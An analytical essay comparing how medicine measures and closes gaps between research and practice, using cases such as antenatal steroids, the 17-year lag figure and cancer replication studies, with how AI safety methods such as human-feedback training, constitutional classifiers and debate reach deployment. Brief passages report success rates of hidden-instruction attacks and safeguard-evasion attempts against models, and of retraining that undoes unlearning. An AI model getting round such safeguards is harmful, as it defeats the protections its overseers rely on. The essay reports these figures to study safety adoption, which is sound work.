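# How medicine, engineering and computer security move research into practice, and what AI safety can learn from them

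## What a translational gap is and why AI safety is said to have one

Translation, a term borrowed from medicine, means turning a research finding into something that practitioners such as doctors, programmers or AI engineers routinely use. A translational gap is a point between research and use where many findings stop. Medical researchers have studied such gaps for decades, and people in engineering, defence, chip making and computer security have encountered similar ones. Some researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent harm from AI systems, now argue that their field has one too. They say companies have not used existing methods that would have prevented real harm.

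### A treatment that few doctors used

Babies born many weeks early often cannot breathe properly because their lungs are too immature to inflate. This condition, respiratory distress syndrome, was the main cause of death among these babies in the 1960s. Graham Liggins, an obstetrician in Auckland, was then studying what starts labour in sheep. He noticed that a lamb born far too early, after a dose of a corticosteroid (a drug that acts like the body's own stress hormones), was alive and breathing. Liggins and a colleague, Ross Howie, began a randomised trial in pregnant women in 1969 and published the first results, from 282 women, in 1972. Of the treated babies, 3 per cent died soon after birth, against 15 per cent of the others, and 9 per cent had respiratory distress, against 26 per cent (Harding and Crowther, *A history*, 2019; Wynne, Rowe and colleagues, *Antenatal corticosteroid administration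 for foetal lung maturation*, 2020). By 1989 reviewers could pool twelve trials, which together showed that the drugs roughly halved the risk of death.

Most eligible women in Australia and New Zealand were getting the treatment in the 1980s. Harding and Crowther put the share in Britain and the United States in the early 1990s at only 10 to 20 per cent. A US National Institutes of Health panel noted in *Effect of Corticosteroids for Fetal Maturation on Perinatal Outcomes* (1994) that about 500 American hospital centres reported treating only 12 to 18 per cent of the women who delivered babies weighing between 501 and 1,500 grams.

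Several explanations have been given for why the drugs were used so little. The NIH panel blamed clinicians' doubts about whether they worked, fear of complications in some patients, and poor access to prenatal care. Harding and Crowther add worries about effects on the child decades later. O&G Magazine's *Making headlines* points to American scepticism about research that had not begun in America. Iain Chalmers, a founder of the movement to review medical evidence systematically, blamed the failure to bring the trials together and show how strong their evidence was, and said that tens of thousands of babies had suffered and died unnecessarily as a result. None of these accounts includes an estimate of how much its reasons mattered. Doctors in Australia and New Zealand had the same trials and acted on them years earlier, which suggests that the strength of the evidence was not the only factor.

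Use of the drugs rose after the 1994 statement and an active campaign to implement it. *An evaluation of antenatal corticosteroid use and timing* covers twelve hospitals in the north-western United States from 2017 to 2021. It found that 83.1 per cent of babies born before 34 weeks had received the drugs, but only 55.4 per cent had received them within the seven days before birth, when they do most good. Some doctors also went beyond the evidence and gave repeated courses, whose benefits and risks the NIH panel had described as unknown. Wynne and colleagues describe a trial of weekly courses that stopped early, in which 17.3 per cent of babies were unusually small after four or more courses, against 8.7 per cent in the comparison group.

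### First translation, second translation and the valley of death

*The Meaning of Translational Research and Why It Matters* (Woolf, 2008) describes two translational gaps, a distinction it takes from a panel of the US Institute of Medicine. The first is between a laboratory discovery and the first trials in people of a new treatment or test based on it. The second is between the results of clinical studies and everyday care. In the steroid research, Liggins and Howie crossed the first gap in less than five years, going from a published observation in sheep to a published trial in women. Crossing the second, from that trial to routine care in America, took more than twenty years.

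Woolf insists that first and second translation have little in common except the name. First translation requires skills in molecular biology, and the people working on it struggle with unsolved biology, recruiting patients for trials and regulators. Second translation draws on subjects such as behavioural science, communication and the study of organisations. Its difficulties are habit, organisations that resist change, shortages of money and equipment, and proving that something works in settings researchers cannot control. In 2002 American funders spent about 1.5 per cent of biomedical research money on health services research, the field nearest to second translation. Woolf thought this was a serious mistake. He argued that reliably giving aspirin to every patient who should have it might prevent more strokes than inventing a stronger drug of the same kind.

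The two-step picture is a simplification. Woolf notes that other researchers have added a third step, and that patients, employers, school officials and product designers put health research into practice, as well as doctors. Morris, Wooding and Grant (2011) acknowledge in *The answer is 17 years, what is the question* that the real process is messy and runs in loops, and they found that researchers disagree about where the gaps lie.

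A related term, the valley of death, refers to the funding gap that arises when a result is too applied for research funders and too unproven for buyers or investors. For example, a university laboratory may build a device that works in the lab but isn't yet reliable. A grant committee may regard building a reliable version as product development, while a company may want to see that version before it pays for anything.

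### How developers build an AI model

To see where the same things could happen to AI safety research, the reader needs to know roughly how a model is made. A general-purpose AI model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers show it examples instead of writing its rules by hand, and whenever it makes an error, a training algorithm changes the weights slightly to improve its performance. The sequence below follows the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The right-hand column marks where a safety method could be used. A safety method here means any technique for making an AI system safer or for testing whether it is safe.

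| Stage | What developers do | Where a safety method could enter |
|---|---|---|
| Data collection | Gather text, images and other material, largely from the internet, then clean it and remove duplicates | Filter out dangerous material, such as instructions for making weapons |
| Pre-training | Run the model through billions or trillions of examples, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips | Control which data the model learns from, and in what way |
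| Post-training | Train the resulting "base model" further, on narrower data and on feedback about its answers | Reward answers that human raters prefer; attack the model and train it to resist |
| Testing | Alternate tests with post-training until the model meets its specifications | Probe for dangerous abilities; hire people to try to make it misbehave |
| Integration | Combine the model with a chat window, web access and other software to make a usable system | Block harmful requests and answers; restrict which files and tools the system can reach |
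| Deployment | Offer the system to users, or publish the weights for download, then monitor and update | Watch for misuse; mark AI-generated content so that others can trace it |

Different organisations may carry out different stages. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose models, and a leading system now costs hundreds of millions of dollars to train. A downstream developer builds a product on a model that another organisation trained. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of a firm whose customer service chatbot runs on another company's model.

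Who can use a safety method depends on the stage of development at which it is applied. A firm that builds a chatbot on another company's model can filter requests, limit what the bot can access and test it on its own customers' questions. It cannot change the data the model was originally trained on. If the model's weights are public, the firm can retrain the model to some extent, but it can also switch off any filter that came with the model. A technique that requires a change to pre-training therefore has only a handful of possible users, and each has to wait for its next big training run.

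Medicine's terms carry over fairly naturally to alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as their developers and users intend. First translation would take an idea from a small experiment to a technique that works on a full-sized model. Second translation would take that technique into routine use across the industry. The line between the two is less clear than in medicine, because AI has no test that everyone accepts as proof, as medicine has in the drug trial.

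### The evidence for a gap in AI safety

The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities is the most prominent statement that such a gap exists. It was published in July 2026, after a two-day meeting in Singapore that May, and more than 100 people from 13 countries contributed. The steering committee included the senior computer scientists Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell, Dawn Song and Andrew Yao, as well as Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Contributors included employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, and staff of the British, Japanese and Korean government institutes for AI safety or security. They are listed as contributors, not signatories, so their participation does not commit their employers to anything, and they did not all agree on which research should come first.

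They write that "many recent AI incidents have been preventable with existing methods." Better methods will not be enough, they argue, unless developers have stronger incentives to adopt good practice and someone holds them to account. They want standards and policies that bring the state of practice up to the state of the art.

They give only limited support for this claim. In the technical chapters, they write that established methods would "likely" have prevented "some" incidents, rather than "many", and they name prompting, fine-tuning, adversarial testing and monitoring as those methods. They don't count the incidents or analyse case by case which method would have prevented which harm. They do identify several specific areas where they think practice lags behind knowledge.

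The best of these examples is software that produces fake nude images of real people. The contributors write that most closed models from reputable developers refuse such requests, while some commercial providers lack effective safeguards. Their competitors already use such safeguards routinely, so the obstacle can hardly be that nobody has invented them. But the contributors attribute much of the growth in this abuse to models with public weights, and nobody has a safeguard for those models that a determined user cannot remove. This abuse therefore involves both a failure to adopt existing safeguards and an unsolved research problem.

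Tools for marking and tracing AI-generated content may be another example of a translational gap. The Singapore Consensus describes standardisation and integration into products as the largest barrier for these tools. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in the second update to the previous year's *International AI Safety Report*, also found that developers applied them inconsistently, but warned that fairly simple editing can remove or forge the marks. Their agreement is not independent confirmation, because Bengio helped lead both projects, some of the same people wrote for both, and the Consensus draws on the *International AI Safety Report*.

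There is also a good deal of evidence on the other side. If adoption means use in building, testing or running systems that are actually deployed, then several safety methods have achieved it. Bengio and colleagues describe training on human ratings as well established. They report that in 2025 three leading developers added protections to new models after their own tests could not rule out that the models might help someone make a biological weapon. At least twelve companies had published safety frameworks by that November, more than double the number at the start of the year. (A published framework describes what a company intends to do, which is weaker evidence than a record of what it did.)

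Other methods go unused, or disappoint in use, because they do not yet work well enough. In tests of major models released up to July 2025, attackers who hid malicious instructions in a model's input succeeded about half the time when given ten tries. In research cited by the Singapore contributors, a few hundred further training steps undid even the most resistant techniques for making a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge.

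The claim of a gap therefore looks sound for some harms and some companies. Nobody has shown how large it is.

### Four reasons why a finding goes unused

When practitioners ignore a finding, there are broadly four explanations: the finding is wrong, it is unusable, nobody knows of it, or nobody has a reason to use it. Each needs a different remedy, and the wrong remedy wastes money or does harm.

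If the finding is wrong, practitioners are right to ignore it, and the remedy is to test it again under conditions closer to real use before recommending it. Medicine has often made the opposite mistake of using a treatment without evidence. Morris and colleagues mention that doctors widely gave the drug lidocaine for 25 years to prevent complications after heart attacks, with no evidence that it worked. Practitioners can also wrongly believe that a sound finding is false or dangerous, as many American obstetricians did with steroids. They then need evidence that addresses their particular worry. Some of the evidence on steroids came about thirty years after the original trial, when researchers in Auckland traced 72 per cent of its children and found no meaningful difference in health between the treated and untreated groups.

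A true finding may still be unusable. Steroids work best when doctors give them one to seven days before birth, but doctors often predict the timing of a birth wrongly. In AI, filtering the training data can build strong protections into a model, but the Singapore contributors describe experiments with it as expensive, error-prone and slow. More evidence or publicity does little to solve such problems. Somebody has to redesign the method so that it costs less, fits the practitioner's working day or needs less skill. Sometimes neither research funders nor companies will pay for that redesign, and the money has to come from somewhere else.

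Researchers tend to explain the gap first by practitioners' ignorance of the research, which was also the explanation Chalmers favoured. The remedies are reviews that gather scattered results and guidelines that turn them into instructions. Ignorance probably explains the gap better among downstream developers, many of whom have no safety researchers on staff, than among frontier developers, who employ people who write the papers.

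The remaining case is a practitioner who knows of the method, believes in it and could use it, but has no reason to. Bengio and colleagues observe that limiting a model's abilities can conflict with commercial aims, since skill at writing code, for example, is very valuable to honest customers but also useful to criminals who attack computer systems. The Singapore contributors go further, writing that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known how to mitigate them for years, but market incentives were not enough to prevent them. If that is right, another guideline won't help, and remedies will have to change what the company gains or loses, for instance through regulation, legal liability, customers' demands or an arrangement for rivals to share the cost.

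A translational gap can have several causes at once. *Use of antenatal corticosteroids for preterm birth in Latin America* found that local clinics needed better supplies of the drug, that doctors and midwives needed to know more about when and how to give it, and that the national guidelines needed improving.

It makes sense to check first whether the finding is true, because every later remedy spreads false findings as efficiently as true ones. After that, the quickest way to tell the explanations apart is to ask people why they aren't using the method. Anyone could survey hundreds of hospitals about steroids, but when only frontier developers can apply a method, there are few people to ask, and their employers often keep the answer secret.

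## Measuring how long research takes to reach practice

The best-known measurement of a translational gap is the claim that research takes 17 years to reach patients. People often add that only 14 per cent of it ever does. Both figures come from Balas and Boren's 2000 review, *Managing Clinical Knowledge for Health Care Improvement*, which pieced them together from studies of different things. Their method shows what can go wrong in measuring an adoption lag, the time between a stated research event and a stated level of use.

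### Where the 17 years came from

Balas and Boren chose nine medical procedures with both a landmark trial and a fairly recent figure for use. They divided each procedure's rate of use by the years since its trial and averaged the results, which gave a rise of 3.2 percentage points a year. At that pace, a procedure that nobody used when the trial came out would reach 50 per cent use after 15.6 years. Earlier studies suggested that evidence takes at least 6.3 years to get into reviews and textbooks, so Balas and Boren assigned the other 9.3 years to the move from there into practice.

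The 17 years is roughly this figure plus the time publishing takes. *Closing the chasm between research and practice* (Green, 2014) lists the intervals: about six months from submitting a paper to its acceptance, six more months to publication, three more to its listing in a database, 6 to 13 years until a review includes it, and 9.3 years until doctors use it. With the shortest review time, these add up to about 16.5 years. Morris and colleagues objected that the longest time would make the total 23. But Balas and Boren got the 9.3 years by subtraction, so if reviews took longer, the last step would be shorter by the same amount. The total would not change, because it depends mainly on the nine procedures.

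The nine procedures differ greatly. The last two columns below show the calculation for each procedure separately, with the year of the source from which Balas and Boren took its rate of use.

| Procedure | Landmark trial | Rate of use | Rise per year, in points | Years to 50% at that pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clot-dissolving drugs | 1971 | 20% (1989) | 1.1 | 45 |
| Pneumococcal vaccination | 1977 | 35.6% (1997) | 1.8 | 28 |
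| Flu vaccination | 1968 | 55% (1997) | 1.9 | 26 |
| Diabetic eye examination | 1981 | 38.4% (1997) | 2.4 | 21 |
| Stool test for bowel cancer | 1986 | 17% (1992) | 2.8 | 18 |
| Diabetic foot care | 1993 | 20% (1998) | 4.0 | 13 |
| Beta blockers after a heart attack | 1982 | 61.9% (1997) | 4.1 | 12 |
| Mammography | 1982 | 70.4% (1997) | 4.7 | 11 |
| Cholesterol screening | 1984 | 65% (1995) | 5.9 | 8 |

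The last column averages about 20 years. Balas and Boren got 15.6 because they averaged the speeds first, which gives the fast procedures more weight. Neither average is much of a guide, because the times range from 8 to 45 years.

The calculation also assumes that use starts at zero and grows by the same amount every year. In American hospitals, use of steroids for premature birth was roughly 15 per cent 22 years after the first trial. From that figure, Balas and Boren's method would have predicted 50 per cent use in about 2045, but the north-western hospitals had passed 80 per cent by 2021.

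### Where the 14 per cent came from

*Making research relevant* (Green, 2008) traces the companion figure of 14 per cent to the same review, which derived it from losses at four stages. Researchers never submit 18 per cent of their studies, usually because the results were negative and they expect journals to reject them. Journals reject 46 per cent of the studies they receive. Inconsistent indexing in databases accounts for the loss of 35 per cent of published studies, and reviews, guidelines and textbooks leave out half of the remainder. Multiplying the shares that survive (0.82 × 0.54 × 0.65 × 0.50) gives 14 per cent. Green's later article puts the total loss at 76 to 80 per cent, although these figures imply 86 per cent.

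The seven studies that Balas and Boren cite for their diagram of this process cover very different subjects, including research on cocaine and reproduction, how well databases retrieve trials on liver disease, and treatments for heart attacks. The diagram therefore doesn't show how long any single body of research took to go through the whole process.

The chain also stops at the textbook, and Green assumes that doctors eventually adopt everything that gets that far. The 14 per cent therefore measures only the share of studies that reach reviews and guidelines. The table above gives some reason to doubt Green's assumption, since only a fifth of patients were getting clot-dissolving drugs 18 years after the trial.

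Some of the lost studies should not reach practice. Journals reject many because they are too small or badly designed, and doctors should not act on those. The indexing problem concerned the databases of the 1990s, and Green expects that it has shrunk. The unsubmitted negative results are more worrying, because practitioners could often use them to learn which patients a treatment does not suit.

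The share depends on how studies are counted. *Tracing the path of 37,050 studies into practice across 18 specialties* (Abdalla, Abdalla and Abdalla, 2023) started from the 2.4 million studies published between 2011 and 2020, and the 37,050 it traced into practice are about 1.5 per cent of them. Many of the 2.4 million presumably had no direct bearing on what doctors do, so the low share is not in itself a sign of failure.

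### Other attempts to measure the lag

The 23 papers that Morris and colleagues reviewed in 2011 rarely measured the same interval. Some measured the time from ethical approval to publication, others from a trial to a guideline or from the synthesis of a chemical to its approval as a drug. Only Balas and Boren's paper measured the time until research was used in practice. Two other works also reported 17 years, but for different intervals. One traced research on the care of newborn babies back through four generations of papers, and the other gave 17 years as the longest time from discovering a drug to selling it. Morris and colleagues suspect that the figures agree partly because citation indexes and people's memories go back only so far, which limits how long any estimate can be.

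Adding up intervals is still common. *Estimating the returns to UK publicly funded cancer-related research* puts the time from spending to health gain at 15 years. This is the sum of 8 years, the average age of 4,407 papers cited in 22 cancer guidelines, and about 7 years for the time before publication and after the guideline. The papers ranged from new to 88 years old.

These estimates inform decisions about money. Morris and colleagues describe a calculation in which the health benefits of British heart research gave an annual return of 9 per cent, assuming a lag of 17 years. The return would be 13 per cent with a lag of 10 years and 6 per cent with a lag of 25 years.

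The study closest to a repeat of Balas and Boren's is *Revisiting time to translation*, by Khan, Chambers and Neta (2021). They too measured the time from a landmark publication to 50 per cent use, but in cancer control, and only for practices whose uptake they could follow. Slides from the National Academies list the five practices: mammography, advice to quit smoking, bowel cancer screening, a combined test for cervical cancer, and vaccination against HPV, the virus that causes most cervical cancer. They took 13 to 21 years, 15 on average. That is hardly any improvement on the matching figure from Balas and Boren, which is 15.6 years, though *Implementation Science*, an article for public health practitioners, compares it with 17 years and calls it a small improvement.

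*Translating Evidence from Research to Practice for Select Interventions in Cancer Control* (Khan, Neta and Chambers, 2022), a later poster, reports that one practice reached 50 per cent use four years before its first guideline. The poster covers only five practices because data on use over time were scarce and the evidence for many others changed too quickly to follow. The 15-year average includes only practices that reached 50 per cent use, since those that never do have no lag to measure.

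The 17-year figure is still popular. Thomson, Zimmermann and Montesanti (2025), in *Does the "17-year gap" tell the right story about implementation science?*, examined 135 recent articles that cited Balas and Boren. Of these, 77 repeated the figure and another 28 cited the review to show that implementation is too slow. The claims also change as people repeat them. The National Academies' *Crossing the Quality Chasm* (2001) puts the delay at "about 15 to 20 years" from the discovery of a better treatment. *Implementation Science* applies the 14 per cent figure to basic science, although the original chain concerned clinical research.

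Thomson and colleagues, who work on implementation, want their field to drop the figure. They say that people quote it less carefully than the original paper presented it, and that too much has changed since 2000, including the growth of organisations that help hospitals adopt research. The second point is weaker because Khan and colleagues did not find shorter lags. A better argument is that nobody has established how fast adoption should be. Some interventions need time for adaptation or for building trust, and Thomson and colleagues cite ivermectin for COVID-19 as a treatment that was adopted faster than the evidence justified.

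### How COVID-19 vaccines beat the average

*From COVID-19 research to vaccine application* (Hanney, Wooding and colleagues, June 2020) examined how a vaccine might take 17 months instead of 17 years. It described four ways to save time: spend more, carry out steps in parallel, start a step before the previous one has shown that going ahead is safe or worth the money, and speed up procedures such as ethical review.

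Vaccine developers were already using all four. The American company Inovio planned to continue its animal studies during its first human trial. An Australian government laboratory took a couple of months to reach a point that normally took one to two years. Britain authorised the Pfizer-BioNTech vaccine in December 2020. By March 2021, 14 months after a Chinese team published the virus's genetic sequence, half of British adults had received a first dose of a COVID-19 vaccine.

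The lag is 14 months only if the count starts with the sequence. The team at Oxford's Jenner Institute had already worked on a vaccine against MERS, a related coronavirus, and had built an adaptable vaccine technology. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, had been paying for preparation against unknown diseases since 2017. Including that earlier work makes the lag years long.

The circumstances were also unusual. Every government had the same priority and many laboratories had closed, so for a while the work did not take money and staff from other research. Hanney and colleagues also mention that around 90 per cent of vaccine candidates normally fail. Measuring only the successful vaccines therefore misses most of the effort that produced them.

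### A procedure for measuring adoption

Hanney, Castle-Clarke and colleagues (2015), in *How long does biomedical research take?*, tried to make such measurements more reliable. They began with nearly 200 possible milestones and cut them to 11 that had a clear date, mattered to the outcome and could be found in ordinary records. These include the application for funding, the first patient recruited, the main publication, regulatory approval and first routine use. They could say only that the last milestone, the point at which a treatment becomes standard practice, varies by treatment.

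Their work and the mistakes described above suggest a procedure that would also suit AI safety:

1. Name the research event that starts the clock, such as the first published experiment. If there are several reasonable candidates, give the lag from each.
2. Name the event that stops it, such as first use in a product or inclusion in a standard.
3. Say how much use counts as adoption, and whose use it is.
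4. Report the whole range of results for the group of methods, including those that have not arrived and how long they have been waiting.

Medicine has at least one good example of the fourth step. *Translation of highly promising basic science research into clinical applications* followed technologies that looked promising in the laboratory, whether or not they succeeded. By October 2002, 27 had reached a published randomised trial, and 19 had at least one positive trial. Five were licensed, and doctors were using one of those extensively. A lag calculated from that one alone would have been precise but almost worthless, because it would have left out all the others.

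The third step, fifty per cent use, is hard to apply to AI. It makes sense as a threshold in medicine because thousands of doctors decide separately. When a handful of frontier developers serve most users, one company's decision can take a method from no use to very wide use in a day. The date of first deployment and the number of developers that followed are more informative.

### Three AI safety methods

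Histories of learning from human feedback, or training on people's ratings, usually start with *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, which Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published in June 2017. People compared pairs of short video clips of simulated robots and video games, and the system learned to produce the behaviour they preferred. In January 2022 OpenAI made its InstructGPT language models, which were trained on human feedback, the default in its API.

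Constitutional classifiers are a much more recent method. Anthropic writes a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, and uses an AI model to generate examples of each. It then trains separate programs on those examples to screen users' messages and the model's replies. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic published the method in January 2025. In their automated tests, it cut the success rate of attempts to get round the model's safeguards from 86 per cent to 4.4 per cent, but added 23.7 per cent to the computing needed to run the model. Anthropic deployed classifiers of this kind with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 to block help with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. In January 2026, its researchers described a version that used about a fortieth as much computing as their own baseline system.

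Debate has a longer history and no arrival date. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then all at OpenAI, proposed it in *AI Safety via Debate* in May 2018. Two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge, in the hope that a false claim is harder to defend than to expose. Researchers have continued to experiment with it, but there is no confirmed use in a production model. (Companies disclose too little about training to rule it out.)

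| Method | Clock starts | Clock stops | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | Bradley Knox and Peter Stone's TAMER, a program that learned from a trainer's approval, 2008 | OpenAI's default models, January 2022 | About 13 years |
| Human feedback | Robots and games paper, June 2017 | OpenAI's default models, January 2022 | 4 years 7 months |
| Human feedback | OpenAI's work on language models, September 2019 | OpenAI's default models, January 2022 | 2 years 4 months |
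| Human feedback | Robots and games paper, June 2017 | Launch of ChatGPT, November 2022 | 5 years 5 months |
| Constitutional classifiers | Paper, January 2025 | Claude Opus 4, May 2025 | Under 4 months |
| Debate | Paper, May 2018 | No confirmed use by December 2026 | Over 8½ years so far |

For human feedback, the choice of dates can make the measured lag five times as long. The classifiers' lag is short partly because Anthropic published late in the work. Outside testers were already attacking a prototype in 2024, so much of the development came before publication, when the measured lag begins. For debate, 2018 may be too early a starting date. It was meant for systems whose work people cannot easily judge, and the models of 2018 were far from that capable.

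Leaving debate out also makes the lag look shorter. The other two methods took about two and a half years on average to go from the main paper to first general deployment. The median for all three is 4 years 7 months, and it will stay the same however long debate takes, because debate has already gone longer than that without general deployment. Three hand-picked methods aren't enough to estimate the lag for the whole field, but the same calculation would work on a proper sample.

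OpenAI and Anthropic each adopted a method that their own staff had helped to invent. Medicine has a similar pattern. In the study of promising laboratory findings, those with an author from industry reached human testing about eight times as fast as the others. Companies may choose to work on ideas that are already close to a product, so their involvement may not have caused the difference. Debate also came from inside a leading company, but that has not been enough to get it into use. We can't tell from these three histories how long a safety method from a university takes to reach a company's models.

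## Checking that a finding will hold up outside the laboratory

Testing a drug in people is an expensive way to learn that an experiment in mice was wrong. Researchers had reported that more than 100 potential drugs slowed amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerves that control muscles, in a type of laboratory mouse. When the ALS Therapy Development Institute retested the drugs in the same type of mouse, none worked. *Investigating the replicability of preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Mathur and colleagues, 2021) reports that eight of them also went into human trials, which cost millions, involved thousands of patients and failed.

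Some failed trials are still worth running. Kane and Kimmelman (2021), in *Is preclinical research in cancer biology reproducible enough?*, give the example of Alzheimer's disease, where many drugs inspired by one theory have failed and researchers can use those failures to revise the theory. They contrast this with an "unforced error", in which doctors test a drug because of a laboratory effect that wasn't real. Patients then take risks for nothing, and nobody learns whether effects in the animals used would carry over to people. Many of these errors come from haste, poor design and biased reporting, which are fairly cheap to fix.

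### An attempt to repeat 193 cancer experiments

In the early 2010s, the drug companies Amgen and Bayer reported that their scientists had tried to repeat promising preclinical studies, which are done in cells and animals before human trials. Amgen succeeded with 11 per cent and Bayer with 25 per cent. Other papers have cited the two reports more than 4,000 times. But Kane and Kimmelman point out that the companies did not define success, name the experiments or explain how they had repeated them, so outsiders could not check the results by repeating the work.

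In the Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology, which ran from 2013 to 2020, the Center for Open Science, a non-profit, and Science Exchange, a company that arranges outsourced laboratory work, tried to do the same thing publicly. They set out to repeat 193 experiments from 53 influential papers. Reviewers had to approve each plan before laboratory work began, and later judged the finished study by whether the team had followed the plan, whatever the result.

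*Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes why a team that planned to repeat 193 experiments completed only 50, from 23 papers. The papers did not describe any of the 193 in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat it without asking the original authors. They left out details such as how many cells the researchers had injected into each mouse. The original authors were very or extremely helpful for 41 per cent of the experiments, but for 32 per cent they gave no help or did not reply. For 68 per cent, the team never obtained the original data. Once laboratory work started, two-thirds of the approved plans needed changes, and the team could make fewer than half of those changes.

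The 50 repeat experiments allowed 158 comparisons with original results. In 136 of these, the original result was a positive effect, such as a drug shrinking tumours. The median size of these effects was 85 per cent smaller in the repeat experiments than in the originals. How many of the effects count as successfully repeated depends on the test used.

| Test of success | Positive effects that passed |
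|---|---|
| Same direction as the original | 79% (chance alone would give 50%) |
| Same direction and statistically significant | 43% (about 87% expected if the originals were right) |
| Original effect lies within the repeat's margin of error | 18% |
| Success on at least three of five tests | 40% |

Errington and colleagues warn that a failed repeat does not prove the original wrong. The effect may appear only under narrower conditions than anyone realised, or the second laboratory may have made a mistake. The smaller effects in the repeats are harder to dismiss, because if the original measurements had been unbiased, the effects should have been larger about as often as smaller. Instead, 92 per cent were smaller.

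### How much a positive result is worth

Kane and Kimmelman treat preclinical research as a huge diagnostic test. Researchers feed in ideas for treatments, and an article in a leading journal is a positive result. As with a test for a disease, three numbers determine how far to trust it. The base rate is the share of ideas that are true to begin with. Sensitivity is the share of true ideas that test positive, and specificity is the share of false ideas that test negative. Together they give the positive predictive value, the share of positive findings that are true:

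*positive predictive value = (base rate × sensitivity) ÷ [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]*

Suppose researchers test 1,000 ideas, of which 10 per cent are true, with 80 per cent sensitivity and 95 per cent specificity. They correctly identify 80 of the 100 true ideas and get false positives for 45 of the 900 false ones, so 64 per cent of their 125 positive findings are true. If careless methods lower the specificity to 80 per cent, the number of false positives rises to 180 and only 31 per cent of positive findings are true. Even a test that identified every true idea would then raise that share only to 36 per cent.

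Retesting helps much more. If a second laboratory with the same 80 per cent sensitivity and specificity repeats all 260 positive findings, 64 true and 36 false ones pass, and the predictive value is back at 64 per cent. However, 36 of the 100 true ideas have been wrongly rejected over the two rounds. The calculation also assumes that the laboratories make unrelated mistakes. A second laboratory that copies a flawed set-up tends to get the same false positives.

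Kane and Kimmelman estimate that influential cancer papers have a predictive value of 47 per cent. The project published 17 full replication studies, of which five reproduced important parts of the original and six had mixed results. Kane and Kimmelman assumed that half of the mixed results would hold up, which gives eight successes out of 17. Their lower estimate of 16 per cent divides the same eight by all 50 papers in the project's original sample, treating every unfinished replication as a failure. This is a harsh assumption, because some replications stopped for lack of money or materials. Kane and Kimmelman argue that laboratories with doubts about their own work may have been less willing to help, although the project found no link between sharing materials and successful replication. The true figure could easily lie anywhere between the two estimates.

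Neither estimate includes false negatives, the true ideas that researchers wrongly drop. The project could not find these because it repeated papers with positive claims. A false positive in the laboratory will usually fail in a later trial, but researchers have little reason to go back to an idea that seemed not to work. Kane and Kimmelman expect the losses to be worst for neglected diseases and childhood cancers, where few rival teams might pick the idea up. Stricter standards of proof would require more animals and tissue for each experiment, so researchers could test fewer ideas. How strict to be depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does and whether a later check will catch it.

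### From animals to people

Repeating an experiment shows whether the same set-up gives the same result. A drug tested in animals must also work in humans, where doctors have less control over conditions than researchers do in the laboratory. In *Evaluating the applicability of replication success metrics in animal-to-human translation*, Huang, Pawel and colleagues (2026) therefore call a human trial a "conceptual" replication of an animal study.

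*Analysis of animal-to-human translation* (Ineichen, Furrer and colleagues, 2024) provides the broadest count of how often therapies tested in animals go on to human use. It covers 281 therapies whose first animal study was at least ten years old. Half had reached some kind of human study, 40 per cent a randomised trial and 5 per cent regulatory approval. Well over half of the therapies were for diseases of the heart and circulation, including stroke, and only 1 per cent of these won approval. The figures imply that about a tenth of the rest did.

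In the same study, Ineichen and colleagues report an "86% concordance" between positive results in animals and in people. The figure is a ratio, not the percentage of cases in which animal and human results agreed. For 62 therapies with at least five animal studies each, they divided the share of human studies with positive results by the share of animal studies with positive results. The pooled ratio was 0.86, so positive results were nearly as common in human studies as in animal studies. The ratio can be this high even if animal results do not predict which drugs work in people. If researchers reported success in 80 per cent of animal studies and 69 per cent of human studies of every drug, whether or not it worked, the ratio would still be 0.86.

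A high ratio is compatible with a low approval rate because the ratio covers only therapies tested in people and includes early human studies, many of them small and without a control group. Positive results made up 79 per cent of the animal studies and 62 per cent of all the human studies, but only 50 per cent of the randomised trials. Approval then requires convincing evidence of safety and benefit. Ineichen and colleagues consider whether regulators are rejecting good treatments, but think it more likely that weak design inflates the results of both animal studies and early trials.

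Laboratory conditions also often differed from those in hospitals. Researchers tested stroke treatments on young, healthy animals, while most stroke patients are old and have other illnesses. In studies of cardiac arrest, animals received drugs after about 9.5 minutes and people after about 19.4 minutes.

A newer review shows that even a much-repeated animal result can mislead. The hormone progesterone had protected injured brains in dozens of rodent studies, but in two large trials, with about 2,000 patients in total, it worked no better than a placebo. The review, *From preclinical promise to regulatory reality* (Entwistle, Cowey and colleagues, 2026), examined 1,257 studies of sudden injuries, such as burns and spinal cord damage, in rats, mice and other small animals. Few of these studies had strong protection against bias, and only 18 per cent clearly described an adequate method of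 assigning animals to treatments at random.

About 20 per cent of the 1,257 studies led to human trials. Entwistle and colleagues then followed 83 drugs and found that three, or 3.6 per cent, won approval as the first of their kind for the injury tested in animals. All 83 had already reached human trials. Only half of the therapies followed by Ineichen and colleagues reached human trials, so their 5 per cent approval rate becomes about 10 per cent on the same basis. Entwistle and colleagues also defined success more strictly. When they included less clear-cut approvals, such as later drugs in an established class, their figure rose to 8.4 per cent.

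Researchers disagree about what the 5 per cent means. In *The 5% Problem*, Sueur (2026) classified 86 works that cited the figure. Ten defended animal experiments, each in a particular field or for a particular purpose, while 12 criticised them and 22 developed or promoted alternatives. Sueur, who opposes animal testing and did the classification alone, accepts that a drug can miss approval because of money, manufacturing or a badly designed trial. He relies more on evidence that animal studies find smaller effects when researchers conduct them more rigorously, and concludes that better animal studies will not solve the problem. But one would expect smaller effects once bias is gone, so this evidence does not show that rigorous studies predict human results any worse.

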